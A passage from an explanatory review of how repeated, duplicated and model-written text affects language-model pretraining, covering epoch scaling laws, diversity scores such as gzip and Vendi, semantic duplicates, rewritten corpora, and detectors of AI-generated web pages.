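Chai and Xiong also used the formula to work out how best to use compute on a fixed amount of text. With 500 million fresh tokens, the predicted loss is lowest for a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs. With one billion fresh tokens, it is lowest at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs. Both epoch counts are close to the critical one. Until compute reaches these optimal amounts, the best plan is to increase model size and epochs together. Any further compute within the range of the grid raises the predicted loss.

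Lovelace and colleagues, by contrast, recommend ever larger models trained for fewer epochs. They tested this advice on models with 0.7 to 3.6 training tokens per parameter, while the grid starts at 5, so the two recommendations mostly apply to different conditions. The limit on useful model size also depends on the training recipe, since Kim and colleagues found that larger models kept improving on the same text when weight decay was strong.

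### Do larger models tolerate less repetition?

Studies disagree on how model size affects the value of repetition. In *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (2023), Xue, Fu and colleagues trained T5 models, which learn by filling in missing words, on subsets of a web corpus. Their largest model, trained on 134 million tokens for 256 epochs, did worse than a smaller one trained on four times as much text for 64 epochs. They concluded that larger models overfit more easily. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), Li, Gu and colleagues found instead that the best number of repeats rises slightly with model size.

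Chai and Xiong attribute the conflict to what each experiment holds fixed as the model grows. If the amount of fresh text stays the same, z grows in proportion to the model, and a larger model should stop sooner. If the amount of fresh text grows in step with the model, z falls only slightly, because embeddings make up a smaller share of a larger model. They tested this with three sets of runs on web text.

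| Held fixed as the model grows | Model sizes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh tokens, U = 1 billion | 127M to 2B | Best epoch count falls: 15.3, 7.9, 5.8, 4.1, 3.6 |
| Fresh tokens per parameter, U/N = 2.5 | 23M to 1.2B | Best epoch count stays between 3.7 and 4.4 |
| Training tokens per parameter, D/N = 20, with half the tokens from text read eight times | 45M to 1.2B | Excess loss falls from 0.032 to 0.022 bits per byte |

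With one billion fresh tokens, models of 14, 31 and 59 million parameters showed no clear rise in loss even after 64 epochs, while models with one and two billion parameters did worse after 32 epochs than after one. When the ratio of fresh tokens to parameters (U/N) was fixed, the best epoch count on computer code fell from 3.1 to 2.5 as the models grew. This differs a little from the pattern on web text, but the change is still much smaller than when the amount of fresh text was fixed.

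Li and colleagues found both trends in one set of experiments, which is good independent support for the explanation. They mixed repeated text from one subject area with fresh web text. When all models trained on the same amount of text, the best number of repeats fell as model size increased. When the amount of text grew in proportion to model size, the best number of repeats rose slightly. They suggest that a developer can choose a repeat count on a small model and safely use it on a larger one if both have the same number of training tokens per parameter. This works only if the supply of scarce text also grows with the model, as it did in their experiments.

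In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a fixed amount of scarce German text mixed with fresh English text could be repeated as many as 15 to 20 times. The best number of repetitions was lower for larger models, though they still reached the lowest losses.

When data is limited, a repeat count that works for a small model can be too high for a larger one. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, repeated a fixed set of 100 million tokens of formal mathematics and code, which made up 80% of the training text. For a model with 50 million parameters, 16 repeats were slightly better than 8. For one with 520 million parameters, 16 repeats gave a loss about 0.5 nats per token higher than 8 did, despite twice as much training.

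Li and colleagues found that changing the amount of unique subject text by a factor of four, at the same model size, hardly moved the best number of repeats. This fits less well with the runs where Chai and Xiong repeated a whole corpus. There, the best epoch count grew roughly as the square root of fresh tokens per parameter, so a fourfold change in unique text should have changed it by about a factor of two. The results may differ because Li and colleagues mixed in fresh web text, and a rule for repeating a whole corpus need not apply when only part of the text repeats.

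### Order, concentration and source

Two runs with the same model size and the same number of fresh tokens and epochs can still end with very different losses, and the order of the repeats can be the main reason. Chai and Xiong trained models on one billion tokens divided into blocks, either going through all the blocks before starting again or reading each block several times in a row. The second order raised the held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Shuffling the blocks within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01.

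The consecutive runs also show that a common check for overfitting can mislead. Developers often compare a model's loss on its training text with its loss on new text and read a wide gap as a sign of memorization. In a 511-million-parameter model trained for eight epochs, consecutive repetition narrowed this gap from 0.10 to 0.005 bits per byte but increased the loss on new text.

Concentrating repeats on less text also makes a model worse, but by a smaller amount. Chai and Xiong compared a run that drew half its tokens from text read twice with one that drew a third from text read four times. In both, 75% of the training tokens were distinct. The more concentrated version was worse in all 18 paired comparisons, by 0.004 bits per byte on average. Repeating only part of the text did about a quarter of the harm implied by the formula for repeating a whole corpus, although no partly repeated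 mixture did measurably better than all-fresh text.

At much higher repeat counts, repeating a smaller pool even more often can reduce the damage. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) always drew 10% of the training tokens from a repeated pool and varied the pool's size. For a model with 344 million parameters, the damage was greatest when it read a pool of about 4.5 million tokens about 155 times. Its loss was then no better than that of a run without repeats that used two-thirds of the compute. For a model a tenth of that size, the damage was greatest with a pool of only 50,000 tokens, read about 1,400 times. Large pools read a few times are close to fresh text, and tiny ones may take little capacity to memorize, which would explain why the damage peaks in between. The two-thirds figure comes from inverting a law fitted to only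 six runs, so the existence of the peak is better established than the amount of damage there.

The kind of text also matters, but the evidence on which kinds tolerate repetition is contradictory. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on seven sources, with 200 million fresh tokens from each. They ranked the sources by unigram entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next token is if you know only how often each token occurs. After reaching its minimum, the loss rose more on sources with lower entropy. After 16 epochs, the loss on computer code, which had the lowest entropy, was 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while the loss on books had not risen.

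Li and colleagues found that the subjects with the lowest losses tolerated the most repeats. The best count was five or six for mathematics, four or five for code, and three or four for Wikipedia and medical text. Their experiments differed from the other study's in that they mixed each subject with fresh web text, used dropout, trained on more than 100 tokens per parameter and stopped at seven repeats. They also ranked subjects by the model's final loss, which reflects much more than token frequencies, and measured which repeat count gave the lowest loss instead of how steeply the loss rose afterwards. With only four subjects in one study and seven sources in the other, there is too little evidence to conclude that code itself tolerates repetition badly.

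Changing how text is split into tokens can reduce the damage from heavy repetition. BPE-dropout randomly breaks some words into smaller pieces, so the same document becomes a different sequence of tokens each time it is used in training. Chai and Xiong tested this on models with 45 million parameters. It raised the loss by 0.010 bits per byte after four epochs but lowered it by 0.022 after eight and by 0.154 after sixteen. It also lengthens the token sequence by about 5%, so each epoch takes more compute.

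All these results concern held-out loss, which doesn't always predict how well a model performs particular tasks. Chai and Xiong's models are also small, with at most two billion parameters, and they trained most configurations only once. Extrapolating from their results is also risky. A formula fitted to runs with at least one billion fresh tokens predicted that twelve epochs would still be better than one epoch with 50 to 200 million fresh tokens, but when they trained those models, twelve epochs were worse in every case.

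## Diversity: duplicates, redundancy and how they are measured

In the repetition experiments, researchers repeated text on purpose and knew how often the model read each document. Ordinary training corpora also contain repetition that nobody planned. A web crawl collects the same news story from many sites, many accounts of the same event, and millions of product pages that follow a few templates. Researchers describe all of this as a lack of diversity, a term that covers three different problems.

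An exact duplicate is a text that appears again word for word. Developers remove most of these, and many near-copies, by comparing short numerical fingerprints of documents. A semantic duplicate, such as a translation or a rewrite, carries the same information in different words, so its fingerprint does not match. Regular text repeats a pattern without repeating information. A year of daily weather reports may use the same headings and phrases throughout, yet every temperature is new. The common diversity scores mix these kinds of repetition together, and each score misses at least one of them.

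### Four scores on one passage

This invented passage contains two kinds of redundancy: "The river rose in the night. The river rose in the night. By dawn the water was higher." The second sentence exactly duplicates the first, and the third gives roughly the same information in other words.

The type-token ratio is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words. The passage has 18 words, 10 of them distinct, so its ratio is 0.56.

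N-gram diversity applies the same idea to runs of n consecutive words. The passage has 17 pairs of neighbouring words, 12 of them distinct, which gives 0.71. Researchers can also count phrases that recur across documents, as *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) does. A high count means low diversity.

The gzip ratio is a text's compressed size divided by its original size. The standard file-compression program gzip replaces a string of characters it has processed recently with a short reference to the earlier copy, so repetitive text has a low ratio. The ratio can also be inverted, so that repetitive text scores high. The passage is 87 bytes long and compresses to 54, not counting the 18 bytes of labelling that gzip adds to every file, so its ratio is 0.62. The duplicate sentence adds only 17 bits, or about two bytes, because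 a single reference covers all of it. The third sentence adds about 23 bytes.

The remaining scores try to compare meanings. They use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings is one if they point in the same direction and near zero if the texts are unrelated. The simplest score is the average similarity over all pairs of documents. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023, turns the similarities into an effective number of different documents. It puts them in a table with one row and one column per document, divides the table by the number of documents, and takes its eigenvalues, λ. These are numbers that add up to one and describe how the collection divides among independent directions. The score is

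Vendi score = e^(−Σ λ ln λ)

The score ranges from 1, if all the documents are identical, to the number of documents, if none of them have anything in common. If an embedding model gives the third river sentence a similarity of 0.8 to each of the other two, the eigenvalues are 0.912, 0.088 and 0, and the score is 1.35 out of a possible 3.

G-Vendi applies the same calculation to gradients instead of embeddings. A document's gradient is the direction in which training on it would push the model's parameters, so the score reflects what a particular model would learn from the text. If a model's gradient for the third sentence had zero similarity to its gradient for the first, the passage would score 1.89 instead of 1.35.

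| Score | Whole passage | Without the duplicate sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Distinct word pairs | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gzip ratio | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Vendi score, assuming a similarity of 0.8 | 1.35 | 1.38 |

Removing the duplicate raises the first three scores a lot because they are ratios. The Vendi score counts distinct documents, so removing the duplicate hardly changes it.

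### Long texts, copies, paraphrases and code

The type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer, whatever the text contains. If a tokenizer has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the ratio for a corpus of one billion tokens cannot exceed 0.0001. The ratio is therefore useful only for comparing samples of similar length. *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), an early study of training on rewritten web pages, compared the ratios of rewritten and ordinary web text using samples of up to 1,000 documents.

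Gzip misses repetition over long distances because its compression format, DEFLATE, can refer back only 32 kilobytes, or about 7,000 tokens of English. If a 20-kilobyte document appears ten times in a row, gzip finds every copy, and the ten together compress to little more than the size of one. If a one-gigabyte corpus appears ten times in a row, each copy starts a gigabyte after the last, and the compression ratio barely changes. Multiplying the number of tokens by that ratio would wrongly suggest that the ten copies contain ten times as much information as one. Shuffling the documents does not help, because the copies still land far apart.

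The Vendi score also stays the same when every document appears ten times, which is correct here because the number of different documents has not changed. However, the score requires the similarity of every pair of documents, so for a large corpus researchers have to work with a sample. If a corpus of one billion documents contained ten copies of each text, a random sample of 10,000 would contain fewer than one matching pair on average, and the corpus would look free of duplicates.

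No score based on words or characters can detect paraphrases. In the river passage, gzip matched three fragments of the last sentence to earlier text, but these were "n the ", "er " and "igh", which are coincidences of English spelling. Only the embedding scores can detect that the two sentences describe the same event, and their accuracy depends on how well the embedding model separates similar meanings from identical ones.

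Computer code causes the opposite error. The blog post *Honey, I Shrunk the Model (Maybe)* (2026) reports that about 10 gibibytes of public source code compressed surprisingly well. Its author had expected savings from copied code, common idioms, repeated licence notices and shared dependencies. Some of this repetition is true duplication, which a developer would want to remove. Much of the rest is probably syntax, since programs reuse the same keywords, brackets and indentation while doing different things. A low gzip ratio does not distinguish duplication from shared syntax.

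Regularity affects how fast a model learns even when it is not redundancy. In *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws* (2024), Pandey generated artificial languages from grammars of varying complexity and trained models on them. The constants of the scaling law changed with the complexity of the language, and the gzip ratio predicted the changes well. When the text was harder to compress, the best use of a fixed amount of compute shifted towards more tokens and fewer parameters. Chang and colleagues included a gzip score in their scaling law for small models the same year. Artificial grammars are a favourable test, however, because the texts differ in little except their complexity, whereas web pages also differ in subject, accuracy and number of copies.

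Diversity scores don't measure quality. A string of random characters barely compresses, so it gets a nearly perfect gzip ratio, but a model can learn nothing useful from it. *Multi-Sample Prompting* notes that a varied set of synthetic examples with wrong labels still produces a poor classifier.

### Exact duplicates in a mostly fresh corpus

The harm from exact duplicates is the easiest to measure, because researchers can insert them deliberately. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) kept 90% of the training tokens unique and filled the remaining 10% with a small set of documents repeated many times. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters perform like one with 400 million, so they expressed the damage as a loss of effective parameters. They also linked it to damage to induction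 heads, the parts of a model that detect when a sequence has occurred earlier in a text and predict that it will continue the same way.

This unit is hard to use because the loss depends on the length of training as well as on model size. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, which left their small models heavily trained and their large ones undertrained. Chudnovsky and colleagues kept the 10% share but increased the number of training tokens in proportion to model size. They measured the damage as wasted compute, the share of compute that a run without repeats could have saved while reaching the same loss.

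The damage peaks at an intermediate repeat count, which is lower for larger models, as in the two cases described earlier. A fit across all their model sizes and training lengths gives

worst repeat count ≈ 2.31 × 10^10 / N^0.96

The table gives the worst count from this formula and the largest share of compute wasted in their runs at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Worst repeat count, from the formula | Largest share of compute wasted |
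|---|---|---|
| 34M | 1,360 | 19% |
| 48M | 980 | 19% |
| 63M | 750 | 21% |
| 93M | 520 | 21% |
| 153M | 320 | 26% |
| 344M | 150 | 33% |

Across 25 combinations of model size and training length, the worst repeat count raised the loss by only 1.0% to 4.2%, with a median of 3.1%. The compute figures are much larger because loss falls so slowly with compute that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. Effective token counts are unstable for the same reason.

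Wasted compute also differs from lost tokens. To convert loss into compute, Chudnovsky and colleagues used a curve along which model size and training tokens grow together, so a run with 67% of the compute has about 18% fewer parameters and 18% fewer tokens, not 33% fewer tokens. These percentages are not comparable to the token effectiveness that Chai and Xiong measured with model size held fixed.

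Training length barely affected which repeat count was most damaging. Chudnovsky and colleagues varied training length from 5 to 80 tokens per parameter, and the results mostly followed the same trend in model size. The most damaging pool size, in distinct tokens, grows with model size roughly as N^1.84, much faster than the number of training tokens. They describe it in their abstract as growing faster than compute, but the fitted exponent on compute is 0.93, so it grows slightly slower.

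Extrapolated to a model with 10 billion parameters, the formula gives a worst count of about six. That would be a concern, because developers often repeat their best text two to eight times. But the extrapolation goes almost thirty times beyond the largest model tested. The formula also counts token embeddings, which make up 85% of the smallest model's parameters and about half of the largest model's. If we count only the other parameters, results from the smallest and largest models suggest a worst count nearer eleven at 10 billion. Chudnovsky and colleagues advise against using the formula as an exact prediction for very large models.

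They also reproduced the hump with a linear regression that could use only some of the variables that determined the answer, which suggests that the hump is not specific to language models. Because of the missing variables, each example contained a part that the regression could not explain. These unexplained parts average out across fresh examples, but they are identical in copies of one example, so the regression fits them as if they were a pattern. The error was again largest for an intermediate amount of repetition. Very heavy repetition of a few examples did less damage because the regression could fit them exactly and leave the rest of its predictions mostly intact.

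### Repeating a scarce subject inside fresh text

Sometimes the repeated part is what the developer wants the model to learn, such as a language with little written text. Sedova and colleagues studied this case in more than 2,000 runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters, mixing scarce German, French, Swahili, mathematical, encyclopedic or scientific text with fresh text that never ran out. If the scarce text makes up a share h of all D training tokens, the model reads it k = hD/U times, where U is the number of unique scarce tokens. With 100 million German tokens and 10 billion training tokens, the model reads the German text twice at a 2% share and twenty times at a 20% share.

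Their law applies the 2023 discount only to the scarce text and counts the other text in full:

effective tokens = (1 − h)D + τU[1 + M(1 − e^(−(k−1)/M))]

L = E + A/(effective tokens)^α + γh

L is the loss on the scarce subject only. The constant τ is the value of a scarce token relative to an ordinary one, M is the ceiling on reuse, and γ is a penalty that grows with the share of scarce text. The effective token count depends on the test. Here, English text is counted by how much it helps predict German, so the same mixture would have a different effective count on an English test.

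The first half of each run was enough to predict much of the second half. The law explained 95% of the variation in loss for German, 88% for mathematics and 80% for a combination of Wikipedia and scientific papers. This measure gives more weight to runs with heavy repetition. A version that counted every repeat as new text explained 78%, 78% and 72%. The single discount law of Muennighoff and colleagues, which does not separate the two kinds of text, did worse than predicting the average loss.

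The law worked less well as a guide to choosing the share of scarce text. In the median case, a run with the recommended share wasted 26% of its tokens compared with the best share tested, though choosing the share by counting repeats as fresh wasted 88%. A version fitted to small models explained less of the variation when applied to a larger one, 65% for German and 73% for mathematics. The law also cannot predict overfitting, which did occur in runs with a large share of scarce text. At a fixed share, its effective tokens always grow as training continues, so the predicted loss can only fall.

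A developer who is short of good text can also accept lower-quality text. Sedova and colleagues tested this with a quality filter on web pages and a model of about 100 million parameters. After 30 billion training tokens, the lowest loss was 2.80 when the scarce set was the top 1% of pages (26 million tokens) and 2.33 when it was the larger set between the 90th and 99th percentiles. With sets ten times larger, the broad filter lost its advantage, and pages between the 95th and 99th percentiles stayed best throughout. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* is consistent with the second result. With a suitable training recipe, up to ten epochs on a heavily filtered dataset gave better results than one epoch on the unfiltered set, which was ten times larger. The choice between quality and variety therefore depends mainly on how many times the better text would have to be repeated.

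### Different documents with the same meaning

Semantic duplicates reduce the effective token count only if the model learns the same thing from both versions. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, tested this by comparing gradients. They altered each of 1,000 educational web pages in ways that kept its meaning, such as translating it into Chinese, French or German, capitalizing every other letter, dropping one word in twenty, or swapping one character in twenty.

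For small models, the gradient of an English page was often no closer to the gradient of its translation than to that of an unrelated English page. These models mostly responded to surface features such as the language. For larger models, and later in training, the gradients of a page and its translation pointed in similar directions. The two versions therefore count as two documents for a small model but as closer to one for a large model.

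They express this with a formula for the effective number of documents. Suppose a corpus contains n documents spread evenly over S different meanings, and the gradients of two documents with the same meaning have an average similarity of ρ. Then

effective documents = n / [1 + ρ(n − 1)/S]

With 10 million documents and one million meanings, a model with a ρ of 0.1 has about 5 million effective documents. The number falls to about 1.7 million at a ρ of 0.5 and about 900,000, almost one per meaning, at a ρ of 1. The formula assumes that documents with different meanings have unrelated gradients. It counts independent contributions to the average gradient and does not directly give the number of effective tokens based on held-out loss.

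The frequency of semantic duplicates depends on corpus size. Kazdan and colleagues computed embeddings for about 190 million web pages, with exact duplicates already removed, then drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million pages and measured the distance from each page to its nearest neighbour. Neighbours get closer as more points fill the same space, and up to about one million pages the distance shrank along a smooth power law. Beyond about 10 million pages, it shrank much faster, so large corpora contain more close matches than small samples suggest.

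In a corpus of 44 million web pages rewritten by a model, the break from the power law came at about a tenth of the size. This is direct evidence that rewritten text fills up a smaller range of meanings, but it depends on a single embedding model with 300 million parameters, and some of the crowding could come from that model's limited ability to tell related pages apart.

The researchers could not afford to train models large enough to recognize semantic duplicates, so their training runs used exact copies as a stand-in. They drew documents at random, with repeats, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million pages and trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters. The smallest models did about as well as with fresh text, even with small pools, while larger models fell further and further behind. A developer who tested a corpus on small models and extrapolated would expect too low a loss from a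 large one. Their correction multiplies the loss on fresh text:

L = L_fresh × (1 + a C^β / S^γ)

C is the compute, S is the number of different documents in the pool, and a, β and γ are fitted constants.

Nobody knows S for a real corpus, so Kazdan and colleagues estimate it from embeddings. Duplicates raise the average similarity between each document and its nearest neighbour. Suppose this average is 0.75 in a sample of 100,000 documents and would be 0.70 without duplicates. Exact duplicates have a similarity of 1, so about one document in six must have a duplicate in the sample, and the researchers' formula gives a pool of about 550,000 different documents. On their own runs, the corrected law had an average error of 0.77% with the true pool size and 0.90% with the estimate. At a loss of 2.5 nats, an error of 0.8% is about 0.02 nats, which would still shift the effective token count by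 roughly 14% in the earlier one-billion-parameter example.

The training results don't support Kazdan and colleagues' claim that part of the growing penalty comes from larger models recognizing shared meaning. Two exact copies produce the same gradient in a model of any size, so ρ was 1 in all of these runs, and the penalty must have grown with model size for some other reason. Most likely, larger models memorize repeated text more easily, as the overfitting penalty of Lovelace and colleagues implies. The gradient comparison is good evidence that semantic duplicates become more alike for larger models, but nobody has yet shown how much this raises held-out loss in a large model.

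### Variety in rewritten corpora

Rewriting produces semantic duplicates by design, and using a single prompt can also make the rewrites resemble one another. DatologyAI, which rewrote web text for Trinity Large, examined this in *BeyondWeb* (2025), a report on its own rewriting method. The company trained models on 60% ordinary web text and 40% synthetic text and averaged their accuracy on 14 benchmarks. One synthetic set contained only questions and answers, while another, from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus, was made with several rewriting prompts. The BeyondWeb method also uses several strategies, such as changing a page's format, tone and structure.

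| Parameters and training tokens | Web text only | Question-and-answer rewrites | Nemotron-CC rewrites | BeyondWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 1 trillion | 50.7% | 52.5% | 54.3% | 57.4% |
| 3B, 180 billion | 53.5% | 55.3% | 58.8% | 60.8% |
| 8B, 180 billion | 56.6% | 58.4% | 61.1% | 63.7% |

The varied sets did better at every size, but variety was not the only difference. The question-and-answer set was made from ordinary web pages, while the other two were made from filtered, high-quality pages. In a separate test with 20 billion tokens, DatologyAI found that rewriting high-quality pages instead of low-quality ones gained 0.6 percentage points, so the source pages probably explain only a small part of the gap. The prompts and the rewriting models also differed. DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so has an interest in the result, concludes that variety becomes critical as training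 approaches a trillion tokens, because the benefit of a single style runs out.

Its comparison of repeated and fresh text is better controlled. A model with about one billion parameters reached an average of 45.5% when trained on 10 billion tokens twice and 46.2% when trained on 20 billion different tokens once. Replacing the repeats with another model's continuations of the original text also gave 46.2%. This does not show that continuations are as good as new human text in general, because the model that wrote them had been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and could pass on some of that knowledge.

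Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, looked for the properties that make rewritten text useful. They used small models to rewrite web pages as mathematical problems, tables, tutorials or lists of frequently asked questions, then trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on half rewritten and half original text. Two of the rewriting models, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2, both had 1.7 billion parameters, but the models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites averaged 16.55 across 12 benchmarks, against 14.49 for Qwen 3's. Training on curated web text alone gave 13.77.

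Qwen 3 followed the instructions better. In a sample of 1,000 mathematical problems, all of its outputs had a separate problem and solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. But 115 of Qwen 3's outputs opened with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared only three times. In a sample of 10,000, 7,619 of Qwen 3's outputs began with "Problem:". Niklaus and colleagues call this template collapse and argue that uniform text gives a model less to learn from.

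Diversity scores gave this explanation only modest support. Using Vendi scores on embeddings, Niklaus and colleagues found a correlation of −0.29 between uniform formatting and the trained models' benchmark results. This accounts for roughly 8% of the variation, so the score would be a weak guide to choosing between two datasets. They also raise a competing explanation for SmolLM2's success, which is that its developers had trained it on rewriting tasks and it may simply have been better at them. Removing a regularity such as a shared opening word would not necessarily add any information.

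The tests that added original text are more convincing. For all four formats, a model trained only on rewrites scored lower than one trained on half rewrites and half web text. The difference was small for mathematical problems (15.20 against 15.31) and largest for tutorials (12.32 against 14.30). Most of the improvement from adding web text came from benchmarks of everyday language and common sense. The web text evidently had a variety of language that the rewrites lacked, although the rewriting models had worked from the same kind of pages.

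A more direct test is to control the diversity of the training text and measure the effect on the model. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model wrote new mathematics problems based on between 0.1% and 10% of the problems in GSM8K, a standard collection. Using fewer starting problems gave a less varied set. A new diversity score for the resulting text correlated with the performance of a one-billion-parameter model that then trained on it. That model had already learned from ordinary text, and the new problems only refined one skill. No diversity score has yet predicted the effective number of tokens for a model trained from scratch on web text that mixes exact duplicates, paraphrases and regular text.

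## Syntheticity: text written by a model and text a model finds predictable

Researchers who generate their own rewrites know the synthetic share, f, which is the fraction of training tokens that a model wrote. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, for example, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) interleave natural and rewritten documents in chosen proportions. Nobody records which text in a web crawl a model wrote, so a developer has to estimate f from the text.

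A developer can measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Chang and colleagues built this measure into their scaling law for small models and named it syntheticity. Syntheticity depends on the probability that one particular model, the teacher, assigns to a text, whereas the synthetic share f depends on who wrote it. The two often rise together, but not always, since people can write predictable text and models can write unpredictable text.

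### Perplexity and its inverse

Syntheticity is the inverse of the teacher's perplexity, which is e raised to its loss:

S = 1 / perplexity = e^(−teacher's loss in nats per token)

S is the geometric mean of the probabilities the teacher gave to the tokens, so it lies between zero and one. Chang and colleagues used Llama-2 7B chat, a 2023 Meta model, as the teacher and scored a quarter of the documents in each dataset.

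| Text | S | Perplexity | Teacher's loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random web pages | 0.027 | 37 | 3.6 |
| Web pages chosen to resemble benchmark questions | 0.040 | 25 | 3.2 |
| Chosen pages plus a model's rewrites | 0.12 | 8 | 2.1 |

Llama-3 70B, a larger Meta model, rewrote the pages. It was prompted to write a common-sense question and answer based on each page or, if that wasn't possible, a clear textbook-style version.

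The teacher's tokenizer also affects S. If a teacher gives a paragraph a probability of e^−300, S is 0.050 when the tokenizer splits the paragraph into 100 tokens and 0.082 when it splits it into 120. Values of S from teachers with different tokenizers are therefore not directly comparable, and neither are their losses per token.

S also depends on how perplexity is averaged. Chang and colleagues average it over documents, which gives a few strange documents great influence. If 99 pages have a perplexity of 15 and one garbled page has a perplexity of 2,215, the average is 37 and S is 0.027, while a typical page would score 0.067. Outliers may also have raised the average in their random sample. The teacher's loss of 3.6 nats is far above the 2.5 nats that the corrected Chinchilla constants predict for a model a seventh of its size, although chat training and a different tokenizer may explain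 part of the difference.

### Texts that the score misclassifies

Chang and colleagues measured only the kinds of text in the table, but we can use the definition of S to estimate what would happen with some others.

A famous human-written passage that the teacher has memorized would score higher than any rewrite. The Gettysburg Address, which Abraham Lincoln wrote in 1863, is about 360 tokens long. If the teacher's loss were 4 nats on each of the first ten tokens and 0.02 on each of the rest, the average would be 0.13 nats and S would be 0.88, about seven times the score of the set with rewrites.

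Legal boilerplate would score high for a similar reason. Web crawls contain thousands of near-identical licences, privacy notices and contract clauses, and a teacher trained on them can predict everything except the names, dates and sums of money. Boilerplate also compresses well, so it gets a low gzip diversity score. Both statistics in the small-model law would respond to the same property of the text.

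Chang and colleagues selected pages whose short word sequences matched those of eight common-sense benchmarks. This raised S from 0.027 to 0.040 without adding any model-written text. Benchmark questions tend to use plain, standard English, which is probably why pages like them are easier to predict.

Memorized passages, boilerplate and selected pages all make human text look synthetic, and high randomness can make a model's text look human. A model draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities, and a setting called temperature sharpens those probabilities (below 1) or flattens them (above 1). For example, if the teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the average S of its own text is 0.62 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.45 at 1 and 0.34 at 2. If people chose the three tokens with the same probabilities, their text would also score 0.45. S therefore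 could not separate human text from a perfect teacher's output at a temperature of 1, and the teacher's output at 2 would look less synthetic than human text. Chat models usually write at lower temperatures and in a narrower range of phrasing, which probably explains the high score of the rewrites.

Text from a model unlike the teacher could also look natural. A newer model might write about events after 2023, or in a language that Llama-2 barely learned, and the teacher would predict both poorly. Human pages on the same subjects or in the same language would also score low, so S would vary more with topic and language than with authorship. The measured rewrites were a favourable case for S, because the rewriter and the teacher came from the same company and the prompt asked for plain prose.

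A developer therefore cannot convert S into f for a corpus of unknown origin. An S of 0.040 could come from selected human pages, with an f of zero, or from random web pages at a perplexity of 37 mixed with rewrites at a perplexity of 8. In that mixture, the rewrites would make up about 40% of the documents if the developer averages perplexities, or about a quarter of the tokens if the developer averages losses. Confusing S with f matters because the small-model law gives higher syntheticity a positive weight, while a high share of unlabelled model output is usually a warning sign. Repeated training on such output can degrade later models.

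### Detecting model-written text in a crawl

Detectors try to estimate a text's provenance directly. Visokay and colleagues used two kinds in their survey of the web. Binoculars measures predictability by dividing a text's perplexity by the perplexity that a second model's predictions would produce in the same context, which is meant to correct for subjects that are hard to predict. Open Pangram is a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-generated text.

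On RAID, a collection of labelled English texts, Binoculars found 73% of the fully model-written texts and Open Pangram found 72%. But on essays and scientific texts that people had written together with a model, Binoculars flagged only 34% and Open Pangram flagged 94%. The models had written a median of 77% of the tokens in those documents.

Binoculars did about as well as chance on real web pages. Visokay and colleagues scored each detector by adding the share of model-written pages it flagged to the share of human pages it didn't flag, then subtracting one, so that random flagging scores zero. Binoculars scored between −0.06 and 0.04 on English and bilingual pages, and Open Pangram scored between 0.58 and 0.97. These scores are statistical estimates, since nobody knows who wrote each page. Even so, they support the conclusion that predictability is a poor guide to authorship on the web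 more strongly than the worked cases do.

Open Pangram has problems too. Visokay and colleagues set its threshold to flag 1% of human text in a test collection. On crawls from before 2022, when almost no web text came from language models, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. To check whether these were errors, they ran a newer commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. Open Pangram's mistakes clustered by website, which suggests that page templates triggered them.

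In other languages, the main problem is that detectors miss model-written text. Open Pangram detected only 36% of the model-written texts in a multilingual collection, while Pangram 4 detected 71%. More than half of the non-English pages in the survey were in languages that none of the validation sets covered. The 17% estimate for non-English pages is therefore much less certain than the 33% estimate for English pages.

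If the error rates are known, a simple formula corrects for them:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

This formula helps explain the gap between the survey's 33% for English pages and the 10% that Bestvater and colleagues reported at Pew. The Pew team also used Open Pangram, which flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. With that false-positive rate and the 72.5% detection rate that Visokay and colleagues calculated for fully generated English text, the corrected Pew figure is only about 13%. It would reach 33% only if the detector had found just 28% of the model-written pages.

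Missed pages therefore probably explain only part of the gap. The teams also used different thresholds. Bestvater and colleagues chose theirs to match the results of another commercial detector, Pangram 3.3, and it flagged far fewer old pages than the other survey's. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Much could depend on how much a model must edit a page before it counts as AI-written, and neither figure settles that.

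Labels for individual pages are less reliable than the totals. On 62,370 pages, Open Pangram and Pangram 3.3 agreed 96% of the time, but their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.61. Since most pages are human-written, two detectors that flagged pages at random at the same rates would agree on about 90% of them.

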